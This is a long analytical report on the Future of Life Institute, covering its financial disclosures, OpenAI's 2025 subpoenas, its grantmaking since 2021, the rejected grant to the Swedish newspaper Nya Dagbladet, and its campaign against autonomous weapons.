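FLI discloses a good deal for a charity of its size. Its tax returns list pay by name and grants to US organizations. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and a breakdown of spending by category, and it directs readers to its entry in the EU's lobbying register for details of its European work and funding. Its auditors found that the 2025 accounts fairly presented its finances. As is usual, they gave no opinion on how well its internal controls work.

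The most informative documents are in the German parliament's lobbying register, which FLI does not mention on its finances page. FLI's accounts there for 2023 and 2024 show what related parties owed it, and those for 2025 list Lightcone as the source of its income. This would be hard to learn from the public copies of its US tax returns alone. There is also a small discrepancy between the finances page, where FLI says it did "limited fundraising" in 2025, and the accounts, according to which it did none.

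The gaps in disclosure mostly concern FLI's related organizations. FLI publishes no chart or list showing how they fit together, who sits on each board and which of them pays Tegmark. Lightcone also hasn't disclosed who received the $10 million it put into a donor-advised fund. It told the tax authorities that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money, so its directors must know the recipients and could easily name them.

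### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to obtain some of the information FLI does not publish. While defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, most of them critics of its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and parties to a US lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. Tegmark received one in August and FLI on October 2, according to Field.

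Only the outline of OpenAI's demands on FLI is public. In many of its subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded or worked with the recipient. It also requested the names of everyone who had ever funded that group, and all the group's documents and messages about OpenAI's restructuring. Encode, a small policy group, also had to answer a request for its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law it had supported.

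Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had reason to send the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring, and the other groups also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have had Musk's backing. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Kwon played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said they were meant to preserve evidence in the existing case. The recipients saw them as an attempt at intimidation.

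OpenAI's suspicion was less far-fetched for FLI than for most of the others, since Musk had been FLI's largest early donor. But FLI's tax returns already showed that outside donors gave it very little in 2022 and 2024, so Musk cannot have been a major direct funder in those years. OpenAI could legitimately ask whether he and FLI had coordinated in other ways, which the returns could not show, but that question hardly required a list of every donor FLI had ever had.

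Aguirre told Field that the subpoenas were "quite broad" and that FLI remained "laser-focused" on its mission. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it hard to see how these groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit, and called it "really oppressive" to go after nonprofits this way. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's own mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". In August, a judge in the case had already said that the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to let OpenAI look into Musk's plans for the company, after seeing how much material OpenAI sought.

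The burden was heavier for the Midas Project than for FLI, which had Lightcone's backing and could afford lawyers. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and less than $75,000 in yearly revenue, said insurers refused to cover it after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The verdict did not address whether OpenAI had been entitled to FLI's records, and no public source appears to show what, if anything, FLI or Tegmark handed over.

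## What have its grants paid for since 2021?

FLI has kept funding research since 2021, but technical AI safety work makes up only a small part of its traceable grants. More money has gone to policy studies, media, advocacy groups and charities that FLI's directors help run.

### The Buterin fellowships

In June 2021, soon after Buterin's gift, FLI announced a $25 million program to reduce existential risk. Tegmark and two members of the grants team introduced it on FLI's podcast as a multi-year program for "AI existential safety". Its most visible product is a set of fellowships named after Buterin.

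The fellowships define the field fairly strictly. Technical research qualifies if it could help reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI to extremely low levels, for example by ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to deceive the people overseeing them. Research on keeping self-driving cars from crashing qualifies only if it is part of a plan to reduce that larger risk.

The Future of Life Institute has awarded fellowships to seventeen doctoral students, eight in the class of 2022 and two or three in each class since, according to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The fellowships cover tuition and fees for five years, $10,000 for research expenses and, at universities in the US, UK and Canada, living costs of $40,000 a year. The institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four researchers, who receive $80,000 a year, and none after the class of 2024.

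These awards probably account for about a third of the $25 million. Stipends and research funds for 17 students come to $3.6 million over five years. Tuition and fees would add $3.4 million if they average $40,000 a year per student. Four postdocs for three years each would cost about $1 million. FLI does not appear to have published how much of the $25 million it spent, or what else it spent the money on.

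Fellows must also acknowledge FLI's view that a fellow who joins one of the AI companies, "even on a safety team", generally does more harm than good. They agree that if they join one within two years of finishing, they will give half of their gross pay, including stock options, to a charity that they and FLI both accept. The rule covers companies racing to build AGI without pushing for strong binding regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. FLI's aim of a research community without financial conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the rule may put off strong applicants. It is also awkward for FLI's board, since Krakovna went to work on safety at DeepMind.

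FLI took no applications for its main program for technical researchers in the fall of 2026. It says it is reassessing the program's direction and has no date for reopening it. Students in the class of 2026 should still have funding until about 2031.

FLI lists 15 papers as results of the doctoral program. One, from 2023, has three fellows among its authors and examines the limits of training AI systems on human ratings of their answers. Eleven others come from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and the only fellow for whom FLI gives a later job. The list is a poor guide to what the money bought, because it credits papers to only five of the 17 students and includes a 2023 survey co-written by Yawen Duan, who is in the 2026 class. FLI lists no results for the postdocs.

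### Grants for policy and other research

FLI's later programs are mostly calls for proposals on a chosen theme. The table draws on the calls themselves and on FLI's *Grantmaking work*, which gives the number of grants in most of the programs.

| Program | Year | Stated size | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of nuclear war | 2022 | $3 million | 10 |
| AI and the UN development goals | 2024 | $150,000 | 10 |
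| Global institutions for governing AI | 2024 | about $90,000 | 6 |
| AI-driven concentration of power | 2024 | up to $4 million | 13 |
| Public and "stakeholder" engagement | 2025 | up to $5 million | 14 |
| Religious projects | 2026 | up to $1.5 million | 16 |

The nuclear program funded university research on how nuclear war would affect people. The two small calls of 2024 came from FLI's Futures program, which looks for good outcomes technology could bring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), more than 100 people or teams, most from the Global South, applied to study how AI might affect poverty, health, energy and climate, and ten received $15,000 each. They wrote about subjects such as maternal mortality and labor markets. The six winners of the other call designed institutions, including a "CERN for AI" modeled on the European physics laboratory.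 FLI has published most of the papers.

FLI announced a much larger call, on concentration of power, in its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* According to a notice at Northwestern University, the call aims to reduce the dangers of AI-driven power concentration and move towards "meaningful human agency". Two grants that FLI published in July 2025 may belong to this program: $350,000 to the Peace Research and Education Program and $80,300 to Formation Research.

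The best-documented policy grant went to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organization founded by scientists in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. In *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), FAS announced an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The study produced papers on the separate fields and a final report, *Converging Risks*, which assessed each risk by the threat, the vulnerability it exploits and the consequences.

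The project ended in May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. FAS planned to give awards there to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal for their leadership on AI policy (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Two of the other three winners, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the activist Sneha Revanur, run organizations that FLI has funded. The reports are research, but the gala looks more like advocacy, and it would be hard to say how much of the $1.5 million paid for each.

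FLI was still funding new policy research in 2026. That August, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced an $875,000 grant from FLI in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The project is meant to identify which signs of this process should lead to closer monitoring or a pause in development.

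### Organizers, churches and storytellers

The 2025 engagement program had a more political purpose. In *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, FLI argued that many lawmakers understand the risks of AI but "do not feel sufficient pressure to take action" because they underestimate how worried their constituents are. FLI's solution was to pay people to organize those constituents. It preferred applicants who employed professional organizers and listed large protests among its examples of suitable projects.

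The 14 winning projects included work with German and Greek trade unions, a campaign to build "parent power", training for student organizers and a study of how Buddhists might take part. One grant supported a group trying to prevent superintelligence and win acceptance for an international moratorium on scaling up AI. A $200,000 grant went to PauseAI US, which argues that nobody should build powerful AI systems before knowing how to keep them safe. FLI still says on its general grantmaking page that the way to a better future is "not to impede the development of this new technology". That text is probably old, and it no longer describes FLI's grants well.

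The program for religious groups followed the same logic. Applicants had to propose "red lines", uses of AI that their tradition considers unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* lists 16 projects. Eleven are Christian, including Catholic, evangelical and Eastern Orthodox ones, and the others involve Muslims, Hindus and Reform Jews. FLI barred recipients from using the money for lobbying as US law defines it, but they can still spend it on many kinds of campaigning.

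FLI has also made grants outside these programs. Its *2024 Grants* lists Encode, the policy group that Revanur founded; The Elders, a body of former world leaders; and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies the effects of very advanced AI. FLI also supported Tarbell, which pays journalists to report on AI, including on the lobbying that shapes AI policy. Tarbell's independence matters because FLI does some of that lobbying.

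Other grants pay people to tell stories about AI. FLI funded online content on AI risks by Gordon-Levitt's company HITRECORD, and gave the AI Narrative Project $250,000 to interest storytellers in covering AI safety. It also funded "Unmasking AI", an initiative that investigates the relationship between governments and large technology companies. The initiative's stated goals include changing policy, though FLI says it has no editorial control over the reporting.

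### Sorting the grants of 2024

FLI's 2024 tax return is the most recent to list recipients and purposes. Grantable shows 11 of the 12 grants, and Kindora lists the other, $15,000 to the research group Metagov. The 12 grants total $6,285,957. The table sorts them by the purpose FLI gave.

| Category | Recipients and amounts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI research | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, $365,000 | $365,000 | 5.8% |
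| Policy research | FAS, $750,000; Legal Priorities, $15,000; Metagov, $15,000 | $780,000 | 12.4% |
| Advocacy | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, $1,500,000; Future Coalition, $25,000 | $1,525,000 | 24.3% |
| Other | Nuclear war research through CAF America, $619,861; a course on imagining future worlds, $247,000; biodiversity, $169,000; collective action problems, $100,000; a contest prize, $10,000 | $1,145,861 | 18.2% |
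| Mixed | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for five purposes | $2,470,096 | 39.3% |

The split between advocacy and technical research depends largely on how two entries are classified. One is general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which both promotes research and tries to shape policy. Counting it as technical research would raise that category to about 30% and leave advocacy with less than 1%. The other is a mixed grant that covered Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and more research on nuclear war. FLI did not say how it divided the money, but most of those recipients are advocates or journalists, and none is clearly a technical AI safety group. Advocacy's share could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to somewhat over half. Technical research most likely received close to 6%.

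The return also omits some of FLI's grants. FLI counts Korinek's grant among those of 2024, but his university isn't on the list, so the money must have come in another year or from another account. FLI tells applicants that it may pay them through "one of its donor advised funds". It also joined a 2024 funding round for technical work on mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce limits on the chips' use. FLI's accounts show about $1 million more in grants than the return itemizes, some of which probably went abroad or to fellows' universities. Research of every kind took about three quarters of FLI's spending in 2018. Even with the missing grants, technical AI research would have to be several times larger than the 2024 list suggests to come close to that share.

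### Grants to FLI's own circle

FLI's returns for 2021 to 2023 itemize only 12 grants. Kindora lists them under the wrong years, but Grantable gives the number of grants in each year and reports a 29.7% fall in total giving from 2023 to 2024. Only one combination of four grants fits those figures for 2023: $6,511,558 to the Lightcone Foundation, $2,100,000 to the Improve the News Foundation, $292,264 for three research institutions abroad, and $35,000 to The Future Society, a policy group. The first two make up 96% of the 2023 total, and Tegmark has held posts at both charities.

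The grant to Lightcone is strange because FLI received $4.25 million in investments the same year, probably from Lightcone. Charities that share directors may have good accounting or investment reasons to move money in both directions, but FLI's "grants" for 2023 were mostly a transfer within its own group.

Improve the News received $8.3 million in three grants for "truth-finding tools" and a better "informational ecosystem", about as much as the Buterin fellowships will have cost once every current fellow has finished. FLI may well believe that better news helps people handle technology wisely. Because the charity is connected to FLI's president and was one of the largest recipients of its grants, there should be an outside assessment of what the money achieved, but none seems to exist.

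The other grants from 2021 were $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for work "in support of FLI's mission" and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the EU AI Act. The $10 million may have gone into a donor-advised fund, which FLI could have used for fellowships or almost any other charitable purpose. Only one itemized grant in those three years was explicitly for AI researchers: $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, for a machine learning fellowship program.

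For 2022, the two databases together list only about $4.2 million in grants other than those to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, so the recipients of about $181 million of that year's money are still unknown. If the money went abroad, the public tax return may list only the region.

### New organizations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied the $25 million that set up the Future of Life Foundation, as Kindora's list confirms. FLI describes the foundation as an incubator of new organizations and major projects, while FLI itself does research, advocacy, outreach and grantmaking. An incubator typically gives founders money, administrative help and sometimes a legal home until they can run their organization alone.

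FLI's itemized grants for 2023 and 2024 include none to the foundation. The foundation's later income probably came from Lightcone, so FLI's grant list leaves out much of the group's work on starting organizations. It is unclear how many of the foundation's projects have survived or found other donors.

FLI has also helped start organizations. It gave $1,113,685 in 2022 to launch Wise Ancestors, which works to conserve biodiversity, and another $169,000 in 2024. The Windfall Trust began as a project inside FLI and is now a separate nonprofit that works on how to share the economic gains from advanced AI. FLI's itemized lists up to 2024 include no grant to it, so FLI probably paid its early costs through its own programs.

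### The $26.7 million of 2025

FLI's grants jumped to $26.7 million in 2025, which was 58% of its spending. The auditors of the Future of Life Institute did not name the recipients, and FLI has published only some of them. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight grants, and FLI gives these amounts for five:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | General support | $1,950,000 |
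| Institute for Family Studies | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project | $550,000 |
| Foresight Institute | Hopeful visions of the future | $485,000 |
| Faith Matters Foundation | Latter-day Saint discussions of AI | $174,000 |
| Talos Network | Careers in European AI policy | $129,000 |

These add up to $3.3 million, or 12% of the year's grants. The other three went to HITRECORD, "Unmasking AI" and CARMA, a group that researches the risks of very advanced AI and uses its findings in its advocacy. If FLI also paid out the full $5 million for public engagement and the full $4 million for concentration of power in 2025, the total would be $12.3 million, leaving at least $14.4 million for those three recipients and others FLI has not named.

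The true gap may be wider, because a donor-advised fund may have paid some of the grants FLI has published. FLI labels the published sums "amount recommended", the usual wording for such funds. The $26.7 million would exclude any grants the fund paid but include new money FLI put into it. Large grants to FLI's related organizations seem unlikely, because auditors would normally disclose them and FLI's auditors reported none. FLI's tax return for 2025 should name most of the US recipients.

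### Evidence of results

Most of the known results are things grantees made. These include the fellows' papers, the FAS reports, and a Purdue University database of political deepfakes, which researchers can use to study fake images and videos of politicians. It is much harder to tell whether any of this work changed a policy or made an AI system safer.

No outsider seems to have reviewed FLI's grants since 2021 as closely as Open Philanthropy reviewed the first round. FLI must have some evidence of its own, since it asked applicants to the engagement program for measurable goals and makes later payments depend on satisfactory progress. It could publish grantees' progress reports with little effort. The fellowships would be the easiest to evaluate, because FLI knows which shortlisted applicants it turned down and could compare their later work and jobs with the fellows'.

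## Why did the institute offer money to a far-right Swedish newspaper?

In August 2022 Max Tegmark signed a letter promising $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish news site, were setting up. FLI never paid. Anders Dalsbro and Jonathan Leman revealed the letter on January 13, 2023, in Expo, a Swedish magazine that monitors the far right. FLI says it did not know what the newspaper stood for until it looked more closely in autumn 2022. This is probably true, and there is no evidence that anyone at FLI shared the paper's views. But FLI has never explained how a fringe Swedish site came to ask an American charity concerned with AI for money.

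The sum offered was less than 0.03% of what FLI gave to other organizations in 2022. The affair still helps in judging FLI because it is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what FLI wrote to an applicant with what it later told the public.

### What Nya Dagbladet publishes

Markus Andersson, who founded Nya Dagbladet in 2012 and edits it, once held a leading position in the National Democrats, a defunct far-right party. Like that party, the paper favors "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories. It presents itself as an independent daily. According to Expo, it has promoted the myth of an ongoing "population replacement", the claim that Muslims are trying to conquer Europe, and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. It has also leaned towards Russia for years. In September 2022, weeks after Tegmark's letter, it ran an article based on a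 fake report attributed to an American think tank, and the Russian embassy in Sweden shared it.

Expo called the paper "pro-Nazi" largely because of what two of its editors wrote. In an editorial for Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, Andersson disputed that six million Jews were killed and accused Jews of making false allegations. Before Sweden's 2022 election, Per Nordin urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement instead of a rival white supremacist party, praising its struggle against "Jewish racism". The movement claims to be saving the "Nordic race" from a Jewish plot to subjugate and exterminate it, according to ICCT's *Russia and the Far Right* (2024), a study from a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague. Holocaust denial and a recommendation to vote for a neo-Nazi group justify the label, though Expo does not report that either editor calls himself a Nazi.

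### The promise and the rejection

*Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) is the Future of Life Institute's fullest account of the affair. The table combines it with Expo's report.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2022 | The Nya Dagbladet Foundation holds its first meeting | Reported by Expo |
| August | Tegmark signs the letter | The letter itself; FLI supplies the month |
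| Early September | Andersson tells the county authorities about the money | County records |
| October 20 | The county registers the foundation | County records |
| November | FLI tells the foundation that it will not fund it | FLI's word |
| December 15 | Expo sends Tegmark questions | Both sides; FLI supplies the exact day |
| December 18 | Anthony Aguirre replies that FLI has not paid and will not | Email quoted by Expo |
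| January 13, 2023 | Expo publishes its report | The report itself |

The November rejection is central to FLI's defense, but it is the only event that no public document supports. FLI has not published the message it sent, and Andersson, who could have confirmed receiving it, told Expo to "go to hell" and declined to comment to Vice.

The timing somewhat supports FLI's account. On October 20, the foundation met the only condition in Tegmark's letter, and FLI still hadn't paid when Expo contacted it eight weeks later. A decision to reject the grant would explain the delay, but so would slow paperwork. FLI could settle the question by releasing an email that shows which it was.

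The letter became public because Andersson used it. An official in Dalarna County doubted the foundation could survive on its starting capital of about $9,500, and Andersson replied that an American foundation had approved $100,000. The county answered that it could not count money that had not yet been granted, and told him to revise the foundation's stated purpose. Some people later suspected FLI had written the letter just to help the foundation register, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the letter did not persuade the county. Funders should still be careful with such letters, because an applicant who asks for one probably wants to show it to somebody.

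### How FLI's account changed

In the letter, Tegmark wrote that FLI had "approved a grant" and intended to transfer the money "promptly" once the foundation was registered. He explained that FLI had to wait because it could give only to nonprofits. He did not mention any further checks.

When Expo asked about the grant in December, Tegmark answered that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia", and asked for the source of the claim. Expo sent him the letter, and he stopped replying. His answer contradicts the letter, which he had signed four months earlier. He may have meant that no approval was still in effect, but then the natural answer would have been that FLI had considered the grant and turned it down.

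Aguirre's email three days later was accurate as far as anyone knows, but it didn't address the letter either, and he referred further questions back to Tegmark. Two days before Christmas, FLI's lawyers at Dentons wrote that FLI and its board had decided against the grant after detailed due diligence and before Expo asked about it, and that any implication to the contrary "would be false". Expo published without receiving an explanation of the letter.

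The Future of Life Institute describes this exchange a little differently. It says it told Expo on December 15 that it had paid nothing and did not plan to, but Expo quotes nearly those words from Aguirre's email of December 18. Expo may have quoted only part of Tegmark's first reply. The institute also had good reason to be slow, because Tegmark's mother died on December 15, the institute's treasurer was on maternity leave, and its secretary was abroad for two weeks.

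FLI made its first public statement on January 14, in a post by Tegmark on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts much of its money into reducing AI risk. Tegmark called Expo's headline, which mentioned Elon Musk, "clickbait". He had a point. Musk had given FLI $4 million in 2021, while Buterin's gift was more than 150 times larger, and no one has shown that Musk had any part in the decision.

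Tegmark's other argument was much weaker. He wrote that Sweden's former center-left government apparently did not see the foundation as pro-Nazi, since it had certified the foundation as charitable and given the newspaper $30,000. But a county board registered the foundation, and the board's questions, as reported by Expo, were about money and paperwork. The $30,000 came from public press funding, which the authorities had denied the paper a year earlier. FLI also gave an odd reply to a question about Holocaust deniers, saying it "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum.

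Two days later Tegmark added that FLI found Nazi and neo-Nazi groups "despicable" and regretted not understanding the paper's history sooner. In a longer statement on January 18, FLI said its autumn checks had found that the paper endorsed ethnopluralism, which was "blatantly inconsistent" with FLI's values. If FLI knew this in November, it is strange that its first public statement challenged Expo's description of the paper without mentioning the finding. FLI could have rejected ethnopluralism and still thought "pro-Nazi" went too far. A simpler explanation is that Tegmark wrote the first statement badly, under pressure and soon after a death in his family.

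Tegmark gave a fuller explanation to Tim Hume, who reported it in VICE World News on January 19. Tegmark told him that FLI learned of the paper's extremism three months after making the offer. Hume wrote that FLI had then immediately revoked the "grant agreement". The same day, FLI objected that it had never issued one. FLI uses "offer" to mean a contract ready for signature, so by its own definition it never made an offer. FLI was right about the contract, but most people would call a signed letter promising $100,000 an offer.

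### Where the checks failed

FLI divides its grantmaking into seven steps. It receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to make a grant and informs the applicant. It carries out due diligence on the organization only after that, then sends a binding contract and pays. FLI had told Nya Dagbladet by August that it intended to make a grant, and it says the proposal failed due diligence in November.

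FLI thought the proposed media project was relevant to its goals. It had paid for educational videos about superintelligence and nuclear war before, and it was open to media from any part of the political spectrum. In its initial vetting, it classed the newspaper as "right-of-center with an establishment-critical slant". It also noted that the paper was one of the few in Sweden to criticize the stationing of nuclear weapons there, an issue that matters to FLI.

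FLI gave two reasons for missing the rest. It said the newspaper plays down its extremism, so FLI did not see it in the proposal or on the website. It also said people now use highly charged labels so casually that many such accusations turn out to be doubtful. The second reason could mean that someone at FLI had seen the paper called extremist and discounted it, though FLI does not say so.

The first reason is partly believable. Several forum users who skimmed the newspaper's front page in January 2023 thought it was a populist right-wing site, but others soon found its articles on the Holocaust. Andersson's editorial was more than two years old when Tegmark signed the letter, and Tegmark, who is Swedish, could have read it in the original. One critic in *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, a January 2023 forum thread, thought half an hour of searching would have turned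 up at least some of the problem.

FLI made the mistake worse by telling an applicant how much money to expect before it had properly checked who the applicant was. Funders sometimes announce a grant while formal checks are still under way. But an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in the thread in a personal capacity, guessed that these late checks usually concern formalities, such as whether the funder can legally pay the recipient. If a funder often withdrew at that stage, many applicants would plan around money that never came. If FLI's fifth step was normally a formality, FLI was lucky to catch the problem there. FLI maintains that its due diligence "worked, but not as early as it should have", and could support this by saying how many other grants it has stopped at the same step.

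### Tegmark's brother

The only connection Expo found between Tegmark and the newspaper was Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro. Shapiro had written for Nya Dagbladet repeatedly over several years, and its site carried episodes of his podcast, *Folkets radio*, which Expo says promotes conspiracy theories. Tegmark had appeared on the podcast and recommended it on Twitter, while noting that neither brother necessarily shared every view aired on it. Expo did not claim that the connection explained the grant. Shapiro refused to say whether he had been involved in contacts between the paper and FLI.

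FLI treated the matter as a question of whether Shapiro stood to gain financially, and said he did not. According to FLI, the newspaper had never paid him and never planned to, the proposal requested nothing for him, and his podcast carried no advertising. FLI also said that the revelations had shocked him and that he would have nothing more to do with the paper. These claims rest on FLI's word, but nobody has produced evidence against them.

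However, Shapiro could have influenced the grant without earning anything from it. He may have suggested that the paper apply, or his articles there may have made Tegmark less suspicious of it. Either would be a fairly ordinary way for a bad application to get a favorable reading. Tegmark was FLI's president and one of three people on its grants team, and FLI has not said who evaluated the proposal or whether he stepped aside. The conflict-of-interest policy that FLI adopted in 2024 seems to cover a brother who writes for the applicant, even unpaid.

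### The reaction

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum began discussing the story less than four hours after Expo published it, and their comments were harsh. Within six hours, Shakeel Hashim, head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in a personal capacity that the story was "absolutely horrifying" if true and that he did not understand why FLI had not explained itself. Forum users were already tense because an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just become public and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to the movement, had collapsed two months earlier.

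The mood in the thread shifted after FLI's longer statement. Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a timeline and called the speed of response people had demanded "frankly absurd". Tegmark's first post had appeared about 42 hours after Expo's article. Hashim apologized for calling for a response so quickly, though he still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far without anyone flagging it.

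Other users thought the apologies went too far. FLI had known since mid-December that a journalist was working on the story, which gave it four weeks to prepare an answer, even allowing for the bereavement. One user argued that FLI must have misled either the foundation in August or the public in January, because Tegmark had named registration as the only remaining condition and FLI now described a further round of checks. This is the strongest criticism of FLI's account, but FLI need not have deceived anyone deliberately. Tegmark could have signed a carelessly worded letter because he expected the remaining checks to be routine. FLI has never acknowledged that the wording was misleading.

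### What FLI changed

FLI promised more internal review of its grants and, where appropriate, outside review. Its only specific change was for organizations that it did not already know well and that were not obviously safe, as a major university would be. FLI said it would ask for more information about the organization, its staff and its history, and evaluate it before advancing the proposal. This is the right fix for the failure FLI described, because the important check would come before FLI tells the applicant anything. FLI did not announce any change to the wording of its letters of intent or any rule about proposals connected to directors' relatives.

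There is little public evidence of how well the new checks have worked. No similar case appears to have come to light since, although FLI has funded many small and unfamiliar groups. No later investigation seems to have found that money reached Nya Dagbladet, or to have established who first brought the newspaper to FLI's attention.

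## What has its campaign against autonomous weapons achieved?

FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015. Most governments now say they want international rules on these weapons, but there is still no treaty. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum in Geneva, had their best chance yet to start negotiating a treaty, but they agreed only to two more years of talks.

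### What FLI wants to stop

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a preset description as an example of an autonomous weapon. It excludes cruise missiles and drones whose pilots choose every target.

The signatories mainly feared an arms race. Autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so if one major power built them, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought such weapons would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. They also feared a public backlash that would hold back useful AI. They acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives on the side that owns the machines, but noted that it also makes going to war easier.

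These are all arguments about consequences. In 2018 FLI added a moral one, that nobody should leave the decision to take a human life to a machine. The two kinds of argument can lead to different treaties. Someone worried mainly about terrorists might accept a very accurate autonomous weapon that only disciplined armies could get, but someone who holds the moral principle could not. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, takes the moral view, saying in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the problem.

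The 2015 signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a phrase that still has no agreed definition. Many campaigners now follow the Red Cross's 2021 proposal that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably. Other autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, would remain legal but face restrictions, for instance on where and for how long they can operate.

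### The letter and the pledge

Stuart Russell had the idea for the 2015 letter, according to GBH (2015). He and Toby Walsh announced it that July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI hosted the letter and verified the signatures. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) claimed only that FLI had "helped organize" it.

More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next day. By January 2016 there were 3,037 of them, about 15% of the signatories, along with over 17,000 other people, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The total later passed 34,000. The researchers mattered most because diplomats could hardly dismiss them as people who did not understand the technology. They included the head of DeepMind and 14 current and past presidents of professional bodies in the field.

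In 2018 FLI announced a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons.

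FLI had no way to enforce the pledge, and two of the best-known signatories have since moved closer to military work. DeepMind signed as an organization, and in February 2025 its owner, Google, dropped a separate promise not to build AI for weapons. Elon Musk also signed, but Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a secretive contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands. According to The Decoder, later phases of the contest include finding and engaging targets.

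In *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, Tangermann treated this as a reversal by Musk, and it does look like one. Whether it breaks the pledge depends on the software. The swarm falls outside the pledge's definition if a person has to approve each attack, but it probably falls inside if a person only tells the swarm to clear an area.

### The Slaughterbots films

FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes made with Russell, in November 2017. It opens with an executive on stage demonstrating a palm-sized drone. The drone recognizes a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians of one party and students who had shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to say that the film combines technologies that already exist.

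Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva, and it soon had more than two million views online. FLI made a sequel in 2021, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, which imagines further attacks on civilians and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A third film followed in 2025.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the first film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He accepted that drones, face recognition and small explosives all existed. His objection was that the plot needed four further assumptions, and he found all of them doubtful:

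- governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody would have an effective defense;
- governments could not keep the drones away from terrorists;
- terrorists could organize attacks on that scale.

Russell replied in the same magazine a month later with Tegmark, Aguirre and Ariel Conn of FLI. They mainly argued that without a treaty, arms companies would make these weapons in bulk, and that weapons made in bulk tend to spread. They said a treaty could stop anyone from buying ten thousand drones, though it would not stop a terrorist from building a few in a garage.

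The war in Ukraine has since tested most of these claims. Scharre seems to have been wrong about production. Russia and Ukraine now make small attack drones by the million and use them against individual people. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian operators had hunted civilians with drones around Kherson. But no government has used them to kill on the scale Scharre had in mind.

He was partly right about defenses. Armies hang nets over roads and jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and both methods save lives. But jamming gives armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, since a drone that can finish its attack alone does not need the link. Neither side emphasized this in the 2017 argument, and it may be the strongest reason to expect autonomous weapons to spread.

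Scharre's view on terrorists has held up so far. Armed groups and drug cartels use small drones, but nobody has carried out anything like the attacks in the film. The nearest real event was Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025. Ukraine's state security service took about a year and a half to prepare the raid, and smuggled 117 drones into Russia by truck.

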